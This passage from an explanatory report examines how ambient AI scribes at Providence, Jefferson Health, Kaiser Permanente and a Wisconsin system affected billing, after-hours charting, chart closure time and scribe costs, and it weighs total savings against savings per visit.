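Results from single health systems vary. At Providence, a large system based in Washington state, billing units rose without an increase in patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*. Clinicians may have provided more services per visit, or fuller notes may have justified higher charges. Time spent on notes after hours did not fall at first but declined later. The researchers guessed that clinicians initially checked the drafts in the evenings, according to AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence's ambient AI*. Clinicians may then have become better at checking or checked less, the same two possibilities as with the nodule software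 in Beijing.

Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that after-hours work there fell by up to 16.6%. The 39% refers to how soon clinicians closed their charts. Like turnaround time in radiology, chart closure time includes waiting, so it can fall a lot even when clinicians do nearly as much work.

A large total time saving can also be small per visit. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* cites an estimate that AI scribes saved 15,700 hours at Kaiser Permanente, where more than 7,000 physicians received one. That is just over two hours per physician over the whole period, or about a minute per visit.

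In Wisconsin, the clearest gain after the trial was financial. The number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. Replacing a human scribe with AI may save the hospital money without saving the clinician any time, because human scribes can save time too. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme in two emergency departments where human scribes cut documentation time by 36%, more than three times the average saving with AI at the five centres.
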